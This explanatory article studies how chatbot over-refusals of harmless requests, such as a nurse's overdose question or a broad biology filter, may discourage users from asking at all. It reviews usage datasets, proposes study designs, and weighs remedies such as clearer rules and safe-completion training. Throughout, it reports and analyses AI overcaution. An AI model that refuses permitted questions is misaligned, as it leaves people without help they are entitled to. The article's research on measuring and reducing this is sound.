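Bank lending records have a similar gap. Economists use the term "discouraged borrowers" for people or firms that want a loan and might qualify, but don't apply because they expect to be rejected. Suppose a bank would reject 40 of 100 potential applicants. If 20 of those 40 expect this and don't apply, the bank rejects 20 of 80, and its rejection rate falls from 40% to 25% even though it makes no more loans. If some creditworthy people also don't apply, the bank makes fewer loans.

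Applying for a loan takes time and may appear on the applicant's credit record, so the existence of discouraged borrowers doesn't show that many AI users are discouraged too.

Usage records leave out the requests people decided not to make, much as a shop's sales records leave out customers who found the shelf empty. If a shop sells all 20 of its umbrellas on a rainy day, its records contain 20 sales whether 20 people wanted one or 50. But the shop can at least find out when it ran out and treat that day's sales as a minimum. An AI company knows which requests it refused, but it doesn't know which topics its users believe are off limits, and these may include topics on which the chatbot answers every question.

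### What a company might conclude from its own traffic

A fall from 3.9% to 2.5% could also be a real improvement. If everyone kept asking and the company cut refusals on the sensitive topic from 30% to about 16%, the overall rate would be the same 2.5%, but about 253 requests would go unmet instead of 740. A manager who saw only the overall rate could not tell the two cases apart.

Anthropic's launch figure for Claude Fable 5, fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, leaves out any session that a user decided not to start. The genomics researcher who would not "even try" to talk to Fable could not have raised that percentage. If many biologists had done the same, the percentage would have fallen. Running the old and new classifiers on one fixed set of requests avoids this problem, because nobody can drop out between the two measurements.

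Past traffic also influences how companies revise their filters. Anthropic said that the Fable 5 prompts it keeps for 30 days would help it "identify and reduce false positives". That should help the people who are still asking. But if most legitimate users have abandoned a topic, the prompts will include few false positives on it, even if the filter is least accurate there.

Conversations can become training data for a filter. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations from a website where people could try 25 language models for free, and used some of the messages to train a moderation model. For each of five categories, such as violence and self-harm, they took 1,000 messages that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, then added 1,000 randomly chosen normal messages.

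If a company built a filter this way from the traffic in the worked example, the 1,000 normal messages would include about 100 on the sensitive topic before people gave up and about 53 afterwards, so the new filter would have fewer harmless questions on that topic to learn from. It could also learn the old filter's mistakes, since a harmless message that the old filter wrongly flagged might enter the training data as an example of harm.

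The mix of harmful and harmless requests could change as well. Suppose the topic attracts 50 harmful requests besides the 1,000 legitimate ones. Harmful requests make up about 5% of the total at first, but about 9% if half the legitimate users leave and everyone with a harmful aim stays. A filter trained on the later traffic might treat the topic as more dangerous and block more of it, which would drive away more legitimate users.

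This feedback loop is a hypothesis. Researchers do not seem to have documented the whole cycle in any AI service, and several things could prevent it. People with harmful aims may also stop asking. Developers can write artificial examples of harmless questions or balance the training data. Anthropic did not rely on past traffic alone when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter.

Tests drawn from real conversations can have the same gap. Zheng and colleagues also selected 200 difficult prompts from their collection to test model quality. A random sample of 200 requests from the worked example would contain about 20 on the sensitive topic before people gave up and about 11 afterwards, so a model that handled the topic badly would lose fewer points on the later sample.

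Their safety test used 50 conversations in which users had tried to trick a model into producing forbidden material. Models did well if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged few of their responses, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The best performer was a version of Llama 2. A smaller version of the same model refused nearly every request when the researchers asked it to classify toxic messages, which is a legitimate task.

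### Who is in the public datasets?

Outside researchers can study the transcripts in Zheng and colleagues' collection or in a similar one, WildChat. To build WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses.

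How a dataset is collected greatly affects what it contains. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It flagged 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. *ShareChat* (2025), a paper on another such collection, suggests that people mostly share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. Few people are likely to publish an embarrassing question, whether or not the chatbot answered it.

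WildChat may even contain some requests that people withheld from the official ChatGPT. Its chatbot required no account, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on sites requiring registration. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, also notes that it might encourage sensitive or disallowed requests. But *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests other reasons for using the service, such as having a low income or living in a country where ChatGPT is banned. Researchers usually can't tell from the transcripts which reason applied.

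People who feared having their conversations recorded had good reason to stay away from WildChat, because users had to agree twice to let the researchers publish their conversations. Anyone who stopped at the consent screen left no transcript. The dataset may therefore underrepresent people who worried about exposure compared with those who worried about refusals.

Some versions of WildChat omit even more. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) notes that the non-toxic version excludes conversations flagged as toxic. If the filter mistakenly flagged a harmless question about overdoses, a researcher using that version would not find it.

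LMSYS-Chat-1M includes unsafe conversations, but Zheng and colleagues say most of the website's users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. Someone testing a model's limits learns something from a refusal and has little reason to feel discouraged, so their reactions are a poor guide to how the nurse would react.

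Researchers can find refusals in these datasets even if nobody has labeled them, because the transcripts include the models' replies. Pasch did this for Chatbot Arena with a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labeled responses.

Finding out whether someone later avoided the subject is harder, because it requires following the same person over time. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes, calls this far less reliable than the account logins and cookies in Microsoft's private Bing Copilot data. A nurse who asked one question at the hospital and another at home could look like two people, and colleagues sharing the hospital's network could look like one person who had moved on to other subjects.

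### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have many more conversations, and user accounts make it easier for them to follow individuals. Their usage reports mainly describe what people use chatbots for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. The charts in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, break messages down by topic, purpose, region and age, but none shows how many requests ChatGPT refused.

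The samples also leave out some of the people with the most reason to hold back. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, data up to December 2025 excludes users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, conversations that had been deleted, and accounts that were deactivated or banned. There are good privacy reasons for the first two exclusions, but people who opt out may be especially worried about being recorded, and someone who felt ashamed after a refusal might delete the conversation. People who closed their accounts because of refusals would also be missing.

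Growth in overall use can hide a loss in one area. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of tasks tried is cumulative, so it cannot fall when someone abandons a subject. If the nurse asked one health question in January and never asked another, health would still be counted in June among the things she had tried.

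When a topic's share of messages falls, the cause is often unrelated to chilling. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that creating and analyzing images and other media grew to 7.8% of messages after a new image generator came out in April. Growth like this lowers the share of other topics even if people ask about them as often as before. Interest in a topic also rises and falls. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. By April 16 they had dropped sharply, presumably because people had filed their taxes.

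Rules that protect privacy can remove a small topic from usage records altogether. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025) matched Claude conversations to occupational tasks and kept only tasks with at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. If refusals discouraged half of a specialized task's 20 conversations, the task would disappear from the results, as though nobody used Claude for it.

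Handa and colleagues found relatively little use of Claude for physicians' tasks, which they attributed to the limits of AI, the physical nature of the work, or both. Some physicians might also have avoided asking because they expected refusals, but a count of conversations can't confirm or rule that out.

Anthropic's more recent reports cover the results of conversations, but they do not measure refusals either. In the June report, a classifier found that 93% of conversations in the chat and Cowork products had produced something, such as an explanation or a document. The other 7% is not a refusal rate, since a conversation can end without producing anything for many reasons. Anthropic also linked survey answers to usage for about 9,700 people, but excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. This reduced noise but also removed people who had nearly stopped using Claude.

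According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), people who have used Claude for longer are more likely to get successful responses. Anthropic presents this as evidence that these users have developed better habits. The same pattern could appear without learning if people whose early requests failed were more likely to leave. Both explanations may be partly true. Anthropic could help separate them by comparing the first few weeks of use among people who stayed and people who left.

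## Which studies could find the missing requests?

A company's logs can't show that the nurse wanted to ask about naloxone, but researchers could still estimate how many questions like hers go unasked. They could compare people who have had requests refused with similar people who haven't, look for the questions outside the chatbot, or ask people what they held back. Six kinds of study could do this, and researchers have already used some of them with AI users, but for other purposes.

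| Design | Use so far | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | Used on AI users, but only to collect ratings | The researchers |
| Comparison around a classifier's threshold | Used on Facebook comments, a proposal for AI | The AI company |
| Study of a rule change | Used on Reddit posts about ChatGPT, a proposal for users' requests | The AI company |
| Comparison with other services | Used on ChatGPT and web searches, a proposal for refusals | Firms that track browsing, and Wikipedia |
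| Unsent drafts | Used on Facebook, a proposal for AI | The AI company |
| Diaries, surveys and list experiments | Surveys used on AI users, the rest proposals | The researchers |

### Randomized experiments

The most direct study would refuse users at random. Participants could bring their own harmless questions to a test chatbot, which would answer the first question for half of them and refuse it for the rest. A week later, they would all come back and ask whatever they liked. If refusals had a chilling effect, fewer people in the refused group would ask about the subject of their first question again, even with questions the chatbot had never refused.

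Existing experiments on AI users don't test whether refusals change what people ask next. Nahar and colleagues chose all 18 questions themselves. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, participants picked two of five topics for each chatbot, but before seeing any responses. Letting them choose again at the end would have shown whether they avoided the topics that the chatbot had refused.

Factors other than chilling would also affect who returns. People who got a good answer may have nothing left to ask, so the answered group may drop the subject too, which would hide a chilling effect. People who got a refusal may not return because they conclude that the chatbot isn't much good. Adding a group whose first question fails because of a supposed technical fault would help. They would have the same unmet need as the refused group and some reason to doubt the chatbot, but no reason to think the question was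 forbidden.

Such an experiment has to be large. Suppose 20% of people would normally return to the subject and refusals reduce this to 18%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The answer is about 6,040 people per group. Nahar and colleagues recruited 600 people in total and paid them $2.94 each, so two groups of 6,040 would cost about $35,500 for a single session at the same rate. A fall to 15% would need only about 900 people per group, but a fall to 19% would need almost 25,000. Researchers should also keep people who skip the second session in the analysis, because the most discouraged participants may be the ones who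 don't come back.

A study needs fewer people if it tests each one repeatedly. Festic, Büchi and colleagues did this in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026) to study the fear of being watched. Over six weeks, they sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts, each with a news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, a participant had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned data tracking. On abortion, for example, one version covered new bans in U.S. states, and the other covered women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans.

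Participants then said whether they would feel comfortable searching for information on the subject, and those who said yes had to paste in a link to something they had found. The odds that they did so were 13% lower after an article about tracking. At those odds, someone who would otherwise search half the time would search about 47% of the time. The effect is small, and the paired articles differed in more than the mention of tracking. But some participants later said that they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university.

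A version with refusals would underestimate lasting chilling effects, which matter most. The method compares a person's days with and without the treatment, so it works best when the effect of one day has faded by the next. If a refusal on Monday still discouraged someone on Thursday, a day without a refusal, Thursday would no longer be a fair comparison.

One earlier experiment suggests that moderation alone may have little chilling effect. According to Festic and colleagues, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2023) showed 540 Americans a website feature that suggested either surveillance or content moderation. Both made people feel worse, but only surveillance had a chilling effect.

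Studies can sometimes rely on chance instead of an experimenter, as Kireyev's natural experiment did. Users whom one model, Koala-13b, refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users it answered. After Kireyev adjusted for what users had asked, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. People who send risky messages tend to leave early however the model responds.

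Researchers could extend this method by checking what the same people asked over the following weeks, ideally with a company's account records. It would be cheap, since Kireyev paid about $0.30 to label the refusals in 1,000 conversations. But the method needs a model that sometimes answers, so the strictest models are the hardest to study. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky messages in Kireyev's data, which left too few answers for a precise estimate. Kireyev looked only at messages that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. Some of these broke the rules, and a study of chilling would have to remove them.

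Figures from studies that follow people for longer need careful interpretation. Kireyev cites research on a banking chatbot in which a single failure to make progress came before about 45% of long-term departures. That figure doesn't show how many times people stayed after a failure, or how many of those who left would have gone anyway.

### Requests just above and below a threshold

Some classifiers score each request and flag it if the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a harmless question that scores 0.79 gets through, while a very similar one that scores 0.81 is flagged. Users can't see the scores, so for questions near the threshold, it is mostly chance which ones are flagged. Researchers can then compare what users just above and just below the threshold ask afterwards, a method called regression discontinuity.

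*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this method on Facebook. One of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that passed one threshold. It deleted comments that passed a higher one and warned the users who wrote them. The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million American users from the summer of 2022.

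In the week after a deletion, people without a recent violation posted about 4.6 fewer comments than they otherwise would have. Users just below the threshold averaged 13 comments. Over four weeks, the estimated loss was 2 comments and not statistically significant, but the reduction in rule-breaking lasted. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting.

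This is good evidence that moderation can work as intended, but weaker evidence that people fully recovered. The 95% confidence interval for the four-week figure runs from a loss of 10 comments to a gain of 6, so people may have recovered completely or not at all. The total number of comments also doesn't show what people commented on, so someone who gave up on politics and wrote about football instead would seem to have recovered.

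An AI version would need to include only harmless requests, which independent reviewers could select without knowing the scores or what the users did next. It would also have to account for other checks that block some requests below the threshold or let through some above it. The standard correction divides the difference in later behavior by the difference in the share of requests blocked. Suppose the service blocks 5% of harmless questions just below the threshold and 95% just above it. If 20% of the users just below the threshold return to the subject within a month, compared with 18.2% of those just above it, being blocked lowers the return rate by an estimated 1.8 ÷ 0.9 = 2 percentage points.

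Chilling could explain that fall, but so could users' disappointment at being switched to a weaker model. If the company uses the same score to decide which accounts get extra checks, the estimate would include the effect of those checks. A user who rewrites a blocked question until it passes also ends up among the people below the threshold. Researchers can avoid this last problem by using only each person's first question on a subject.

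The result would apply only to borderline questions, so it would reveal little about subjects that a service always blocks, where users have the best reason to give up. Only the company has the scores, and it may have kept them only for flagged chats. The comparison also needs the scores of questions that narrowly passed.

### When a company changes its rules

Anthropic narrowed Claude Fable 5's biology filter on August 7, 2026, and could still analyze the change as a natural experiment. If the old filter had taught people to stop asking harmless biology questions, those questions should have returned gradually as people discovered the change, and most slowly among people the filter had flagged before. If nobody had held back, the number of questions should have stayed about the same, with Fable 5 itself answering more of them. Anthropic has reported how far fallbacks fell in its testing,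 but that figure is consistent with either possibility.

Several other things could have changed the number of questions in August.

| Explanation | Expected pattern in harmless biology questions after August 7 |
|---|---|
| Nobody had held back | Little change |
| Chilling | A slow rise, weakest among people with earlier fallbacks |
| Curiosity after the publicity | A quick rise that soon fades, even among people with no earlier fallbacks |
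| Better answers | A rise among people who had never stopped asking |
| A new school year | A similar rise on other AI services |

Publicity makes the results harder to interpret. Flagged users might return as soon as they read the announcement, rather than slowly as predicted. If they then kept asking, this would still be evidence that they had been holding back.

A fair comparison group is also hard to find. At launch, nearly everyone who asked Fable 5 about biology had a fallback, and most people without one presumably had little interest in the subject. To address this, Anthropic could count the biology questions each person sent to its older models in May, before Fable 5 came out. It could then compare people who asked equally often in May but had different numbers of fallbacks in the summer.

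Even then, a temporary need could look like chilling. A student preparing for a biology exam in July might have had a dozen fallbacks and then no reason to ask anything in August. To check for this, Anthropic could compare such users with people who asked another of its models similar questions in July. If the number of questions from both groups fell equally in August, the fallbacks were probably not the cause.

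The timing makes all of this harder. Fable 5 was unavailable from June 12 to July 1, so people had only about 40 days with the broad filter, in two separate periods. The fallback model also improved over the summer, so a fallback in August was probably less of a setback for users than one in June. On September 1, as Axios reported, Anthropic released new models and further changes to its safeguards. That leaves 25 days to observe a return that might take months. Anthropic has also introduced a verification program that gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards, and it would need to analyze those users separately.

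Outsiders can study only public reactions to moderation changes. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit posts with a timeline of ChatGPT's product changes and looked for points where the trend in a topic shifted. At one such point, posts about censorship and content restrictions went from nearly flat to clearly growing. This method can show when users noticed a change, but it measures complaints rather than the requests users make.

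Rule changes don't always make people hold back. Festic and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Maaß and coauthors that examined the effect of a German law against online hate speech on more than 7 million comments, posted on ten Facebook pages run by political parties and news outlets. The share of deleted comments rose slightly in the two months after the law took effect, but the number and tone of comments showed no other sign of self-censorship.

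### Following the question elsewhere

None of the designs so far can show whether a missing question was dropped or asked on another service. Suppose a group of users sends a chatbot 1,000 fewer biology questions a week and makes 600 more biology searches on Google. They may have moved 600 questions to Google and dropped 400. But if it takes three searches to replace one chatbot answer, they moved only 200 and dropped 800.

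A change of this size would not show up in Google's overall traffic, so researchers have to follow individuals. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) followed 45,386 U.S. households from October 2024 to July 2025, using desktop browsing records from the Comscore panel. After a household started using ChatGPT, its weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly and then fell. In weeks 20 to 30, they were about 39% below their earlier average. Records like these can capture people moving between chatbots and search engines.

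The browsing records do not include the text of the prompts, so Shi and colleagues inferred what people were doing from the websites they visited in the 15 minutes before and after using ChatGPT. They also could not see refusals. A study of displacement would have to ask panel members to share their chat histories as well. If a chatbot refused someone's request and that person began taking later questions on the subject straight to Google, the researchers could count those questions as displaced. If no search followed, the person might have dropped the subject or asked a pharmacist, which leaves no trace online.

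Displacement is easier to detect when it affects a whole country at once. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. Google searches about VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, jumped on the first working day of the ban and returned to normal over the next three days. More Italians also used Tor bridges, which help people get around blocks. Many people evidently looked for a way back to ChatGPT. However, a widely known ban differs from scattered refusals that people encounter alone.

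Festic and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Rosso and coauthors, which found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that markets itself on privacy, increased after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. Some of the sensitive searches that disappeared from Google that summer may have moved there.

Researchers could look for the missing requests in Wikipedia's public page views. If a chatbot began refusing questions about a subject in German but not in French, users who turned to Wikipedia instead might increase traffic to the German articles on it. News that mattered only to German speakers could have the same effect, so researchers would need to check for it. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared matched language versions of the same articles in this way to study Google's AI-generated summaries.

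Outside researchers may eventually get better data from OpenAI. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. That law lets approved researchers request data from the largest services to study risks to society, including risks to freedom of expression and information.

### Unsent drafts

Sometimes people start to type a question and then decide not to send it. *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (Das and Kramer, 2013) measured this behavior directly for posts and comments. Sauvik Das, a Carnegie Mellon doctoral student who had interned at Facebook, and Adam Kramer, a data scientist there, studied 3.9 million users over 17 days. They recorded each time someone typed more than five characters into a post or comment box and shared nothing within ten minutes.

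In Das and Kramer's study, 71% of users abandoned at least one post or comment. They abandoned about a third of posts, compared with 13% of comments, according to figures quoted by Hyperallergic. Status updates and posts to groups were the most likely to go unshared. Das and Kramer thought this was because it is harder to judge who will read a post than who will read a comment.

The results also varied with who the users and their friends were. Men abandoned more posts than women did, especially if most of their friends were men, but they did not abandon more comments. Users who controlled their audience more carefully abandoned more posts. Users whose friends were more diverse in age and politics abandoned less of what they wrote, which is surprising if people mainly hold back for fear of offending someone.

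The 71% is not an estimate of chilling. Das and Kramer warned that they had probably counted many false positives, as Outside the Beltway's *29% of Facebook Users Have No Filter Whatsoever* noted. Someone who stopped typing to answer the phone would have counted as censoring themselves. So would someone who deleted a tactless joke, which was probably the right decision in most cases.

The study also alarmed people who had assumed Facebook could not see what they deleted. Das and Kramer said they recorded only whether someone entered text, not the text itself. Slate (2013) pointed out that the same code could have sent Facebook the words, and that users neither expected this monitoring nor benefited from it. A Facebook representative told Slate that the company's data policy covered self-censorship as a type of "interaction". Slate also objected to the purpose of the research, because Das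 and Kramer had written that Facebook "loses value" when people don't post.

An AI company could run a similar study by comparing how often people abandon drafts before and after a refusal. An increase only on the refused subject would suggest chilling. But Das and Kramer recorded only whether someone typed something, and that kind of record would not reveal the subject. To identify it, the company would have to analyze questions that people had decided not to send, which are likely to include some of the most private things they type.

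Software on the user's device could reduce the intrusion by sorting each draft into a broad category, such as "health", and sending the company only weekly counts. The company should still ask permission. The people most afraid of being recorded would probably decline, and those who agreed might type more cautiously because they knew about the study.

A study of drafts would also miss much of what researchers want to find. If the nurse changed "overdose" to "medication safety" and sent the question within ten minutes, Das and Kramer's rule would count it as a normal message. Her question about naloxone would not appear because she never started typing it.

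### Asking people what they held back

A diary study could capture the naloxone question. Every few days, an app would ask participants whether they had decided against asking an AI something, what the subject was, why they held back, and whether they found the answer elsewhere. If participants also shared their chat histories, researchers could check whether they reported more unasked questions after a refusal, and whether they gave an expected refusal as the reason.

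If participants in a diary study recorded more unasked questions after a refusal, that alone would not show that the refusal deterred them. People tend to meet refusals while dealing with a sensitive problem, which is also when they have the most sensitive questions to hold back. Participants' stated reasons would help separate the two explanations, though people don't always know why they didn't ask a question. Regular reminders to fill in the diary may also make participants notice hesitations they would otherwise have forgotten, or encourage them to ask questions they would have dropped.

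A one-time survey is cheaper but relies more on memory. Festic and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Latzer and coauthors in which between 20% and 45% of 1,202 Swiss internet users said they held back from various online activities because of data collection. Answers like these show that the experience is familiar, but not how many questions people gave up or whether any of those questions mattered.

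Some people may not want to admit what they avoided asking, but a list experiment lets them do so indirectly. Researchers give half of the respondents four ordinary statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a meal", and ask how many are true, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus a fifth statement, "I have avoided asking a chatbot about my sexual health because I thought it would refuse." If the average is 1.90 for the short list and 2.02 for the long one, about 12% of people have avoided the subject for that reason.

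This privacy requires a much larger sample. If the answers have a standard deviation of about 1, researchers would need roughly 6,100 people to estimate the 12% to within 5 percentage points, compared with about 160 for a direct question. The method also fails to protect anyone to whom every statement applies, because answering "five" reveals their secret. List experiments are therefore worth using only for embarrassing or risky subjects. Few people would mind admitting that they had avoided asking a chatbot about tax, so researchers could ask about that directly.

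Researchers can also use a survey to change what respondents believe. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) did this in Kazakhstan and found that perceived surveillance discouraged political expression. Researchers could tell a random half of surveyed AI users how often a chatbot refuses harmless medical questions, then let everyone write a question to send to it. The effect would probably be smaller than in Kazakhstan, where people who criticize their government have far more to fear than a refusal.

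### The smallest convincing combination

A randomized experiment with a diary, together with one study of real users at an AI company, would make a strong case. The experiment would show whether refusals cause people to avoid a subject. For several weeks afterwards, participants would record in the diary whether they still had questions about it and where they took them. The company's study would show whether the same thing happens when people have their own accounts and their own reasons for asking. Preferably, it would compare users whose requests scored just above and just below a classifier's threshold.

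The most persuasive result would be a fall in harmless questions on the refused subject in both studies, with little change on unrelated subjects. In the experiment, the refused group should also return less often than the group that met a technical fault, and their diaries should contain questions they still wanted to ask but expected the chatbot to refuse. If the effect appeared only in the experiment, participants may have been reacting to an unfamiliar chatbot they had no need to use again. If it appeared only at the company, people might have been leaving for a better service.

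If both studies were large enough to detect a fall from 20% to 18% and neither found one, large chilling effects would be unlikely, at least for the subjects and users they covered. Kireyev's results are a reason not to generalize further, because the effect of a refusal differed between samples even with the same model and website. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in a general sample of conversations and by 2.9 points in a riskier one.

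### Refusing harmless requests on purpose

An experiment that refuses harmless questions deliberately exposes its participants to the harm it is meant to study. If someone asks how long naloxone works because a friend has just overdosed, no research finding would justify withholding the answer. Researchers would have to exclude emergencies, mental health crises and urgent medical questions. But people are less likely to feel ashamed or afraid when they ask about safer subjects, so an ethical experiment will probably underestimate chilling where it is most harmful.

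A better option, when a company already plans to loosen a filter, is to give the new version to a random half of users a few weeks before the rest. Nobody would get a refusal that the old filter would not have given, although half would wait longer for the improvement. Kireyev notes that experiments on refusals usually require a company to answer risky requests it would otherwise block. That objection is much weaker if the company has already decided that the new filter is safe enough for everyone.

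Anthropic could have done this in August. It could also have sent a notice about the change to a random half of the people who had previously had biology fallbacks. If that half had then asked more harmless biology questions than the other half, the most likely explanation would be that some of them had been holding back. Businesses that build products on another company's model usually can't run the first kind of experiment, because they don't control what the model refuses, but they could still send notices.

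Researchers who refuse people on purpose will probably have to conceal the reason at first. Festic and colleagues told participants that their study was about reading news online and explained its real purpose at the end. After an experiment on refusals, researchers should explain that they chose the refusals at random and that nothing was wrong with the questions, and they should provide the missing answers. They also have to reach people who dropped out, who may be the ones who took the refusal most seriously and might otherwise keep avoiding the subject.

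## Would clearer rules and better explanations help?

The nurse has misjudged her chatbot's rules and needs to learn that it would already answer her question about naloxone. A biologist who gave up on Claude Fable 5 in June had judged its filter correctly and needed the filter to change. Companies have several remedies, which address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it changes | Whom it may miss |
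|---|---|---|
| A more accurate filter | How often harmless requests fail | People who have already stopped asking |
| Clear rules in advance | How well users can predict a refusal | People who do not read or believe the rules |
| A specific reason | What users conclude from a refusal | People who stopped after an earlier, unexplained one |
| A partial answer | What users get instead of a refusal | People who do not notice what is missing |
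| A visible fallback | Whether users know which model answered | People who need the stronger model |
| A clarifying question | How much the service knows about the purpose | People who do not want to reveal more |
| An appeal | Whether anyone corrects a mistake | People who would sooner drop the question |
| Trusted access | How often vetted professionals meet a refusal | Students, patients and others without credentials |
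| Notice of a loosened rule | What people who stopped asking believe | People who never see the notice |

### Fewer mistakes and clearer limits

Reducing errors mainly protects people who have not yet given up, because those who have already stopped asking don't find out about the improvement. In the model of the decision to ask, about 16% of fearful users eventually stop if the service refuses 10% of their requests at random, but only about 6.5% stop if it refuses 5%.

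Clear limits can help even when they are stricter. Suppose people have 500 questions about dangerous doses and 500 about first aid, and a chatbot refuses half of the dosing questions and 10% of the first-aid questions. If people ask every question, they get 700 answers. If the company instead promised to answer every first-aid question and no dosing questions, they would get 500. The strict rule is worse for people who keep asking, but it produces more answers overall if uncertainty would otherwise deter people from asking more than 29% of their questions.

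Predictability may also make a refusal less unpleasant. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, participants' reactions depended far more on whether the response matched their expectations than on the motive they had been given. But they rated this match only after seeing the response, so some may have called a response unexpected because they disliked it.

In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) tested a Reddit feature that checked drafts against a community's rules and displayed a message if something was wrong, such as a missing question mark in a community for questions. They randomly assigned 97,616 people in 33 communities to use Reddit with or without the feature.

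People with the feature started 5.7% fewer posts and submitted 13% fewer, yet 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. They were no more active in the following weeks. The drop in drafts could mean people wasted fewer attempts or that the messages discouraged some of them.

A chatbot could similarly warn users that a question is likely to trigger a filter and suggest a wording that would not. More of their questions should then succeed, but the Reddit experiment gives little reason to expect them to ask more often. The warnings would also raise the same privacy concerns as a study of unsent drafts.

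### What people learn from an explanation

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied how Reddit users posted after moderators explained why they had removed a post. Using a sample of 32 million posts, they sorted the explanations by topic and used regression models to relate them to users' later posts. They found that users who received explanations were less likely to have future posts removed, and that explanations from human moderators were not significantly better than those from bots at reducing the odds of removal.

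*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) found that people who received explanations also posted less afterwards. They may have learned which posts to avoid, or the explanation may have made the rejection feel more deliberate. The data can't separate these possibilities, and moderators may also explain some kinds of removal more often than others.

The Reddit findings suggest that automated explanations can teach people a rule as well as human explanations can. They apply less well to over-refusals. An accurate explanation helps someone whose post broke a rule follow it next time, but a chatbot that confidently explains why it refused a legitimate question may teach the user a rule that doesn't exist. If the nurse's chatbot had told her that it could not discuss overdoses, she would have had even more reason not to ask about naloxone.

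The source of an explanation may matter too. *Who, Why, and How* compared Reddit users whose removal messages came from bots, individual moderators or shared moderator accounts. It scored self-censorship from 0 to 1, based on how sharply a user's posting fell. Users messaged by bots scored on average 0.072 lower than those messaged by individual moderators, and 0.085 lower than those messaged by shared accounts. The researchers suggest that people see a bot as applying a rule rather than judging them.

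The study was observational, and some of the drop in posting may have been posts that would have broken the rules. But bots had lower self-censorship scores for every type of violation, so the difference wasn't only because bots handled milder cases. Longer messages were associated with more repeat violations when the original offense was serious. Explanations that gave reasons, however, seemed to help with formatting rules, which users could easily follow next time.

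A chatbot's automated refusal can read like a personal judgment. Li and colleagues distinguish reasons for refusal partly by where they place responsibility. Citing the model's inability places it on the model, citing company policy places it on the company, and calling the request unethical places it on the user. After a mistaken refusal, the most accurate message might be something like "Our filter flags many questions about overdoses, including legitimate ones." The nurse would learn that the filter might be wrong and that she had not necessarily done anything improper.

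### Partial answers instead of refusals

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5 to try to reduce the need for refusals. Earlier models learned to judge from a prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3, for example, fully answered a technical question about igniting a fireworks compound but refused a blunter request for the same information.

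The newer method judges the safety of the answer instead. The model learns to answer harmless questions fully, give only general information when details could be dangerous, and refuse with alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe. Each training answer earns a reward

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe partial answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness earns 0.6. The model therefore has a reason to help as much as it safely can.

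Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, and another AI model graded the answers. The new training method made answers safer when a prompt could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The helpfulness of safe answers, graded on a four-point scale, rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous prompts and by more than a point for prompts the grader considered malicious.

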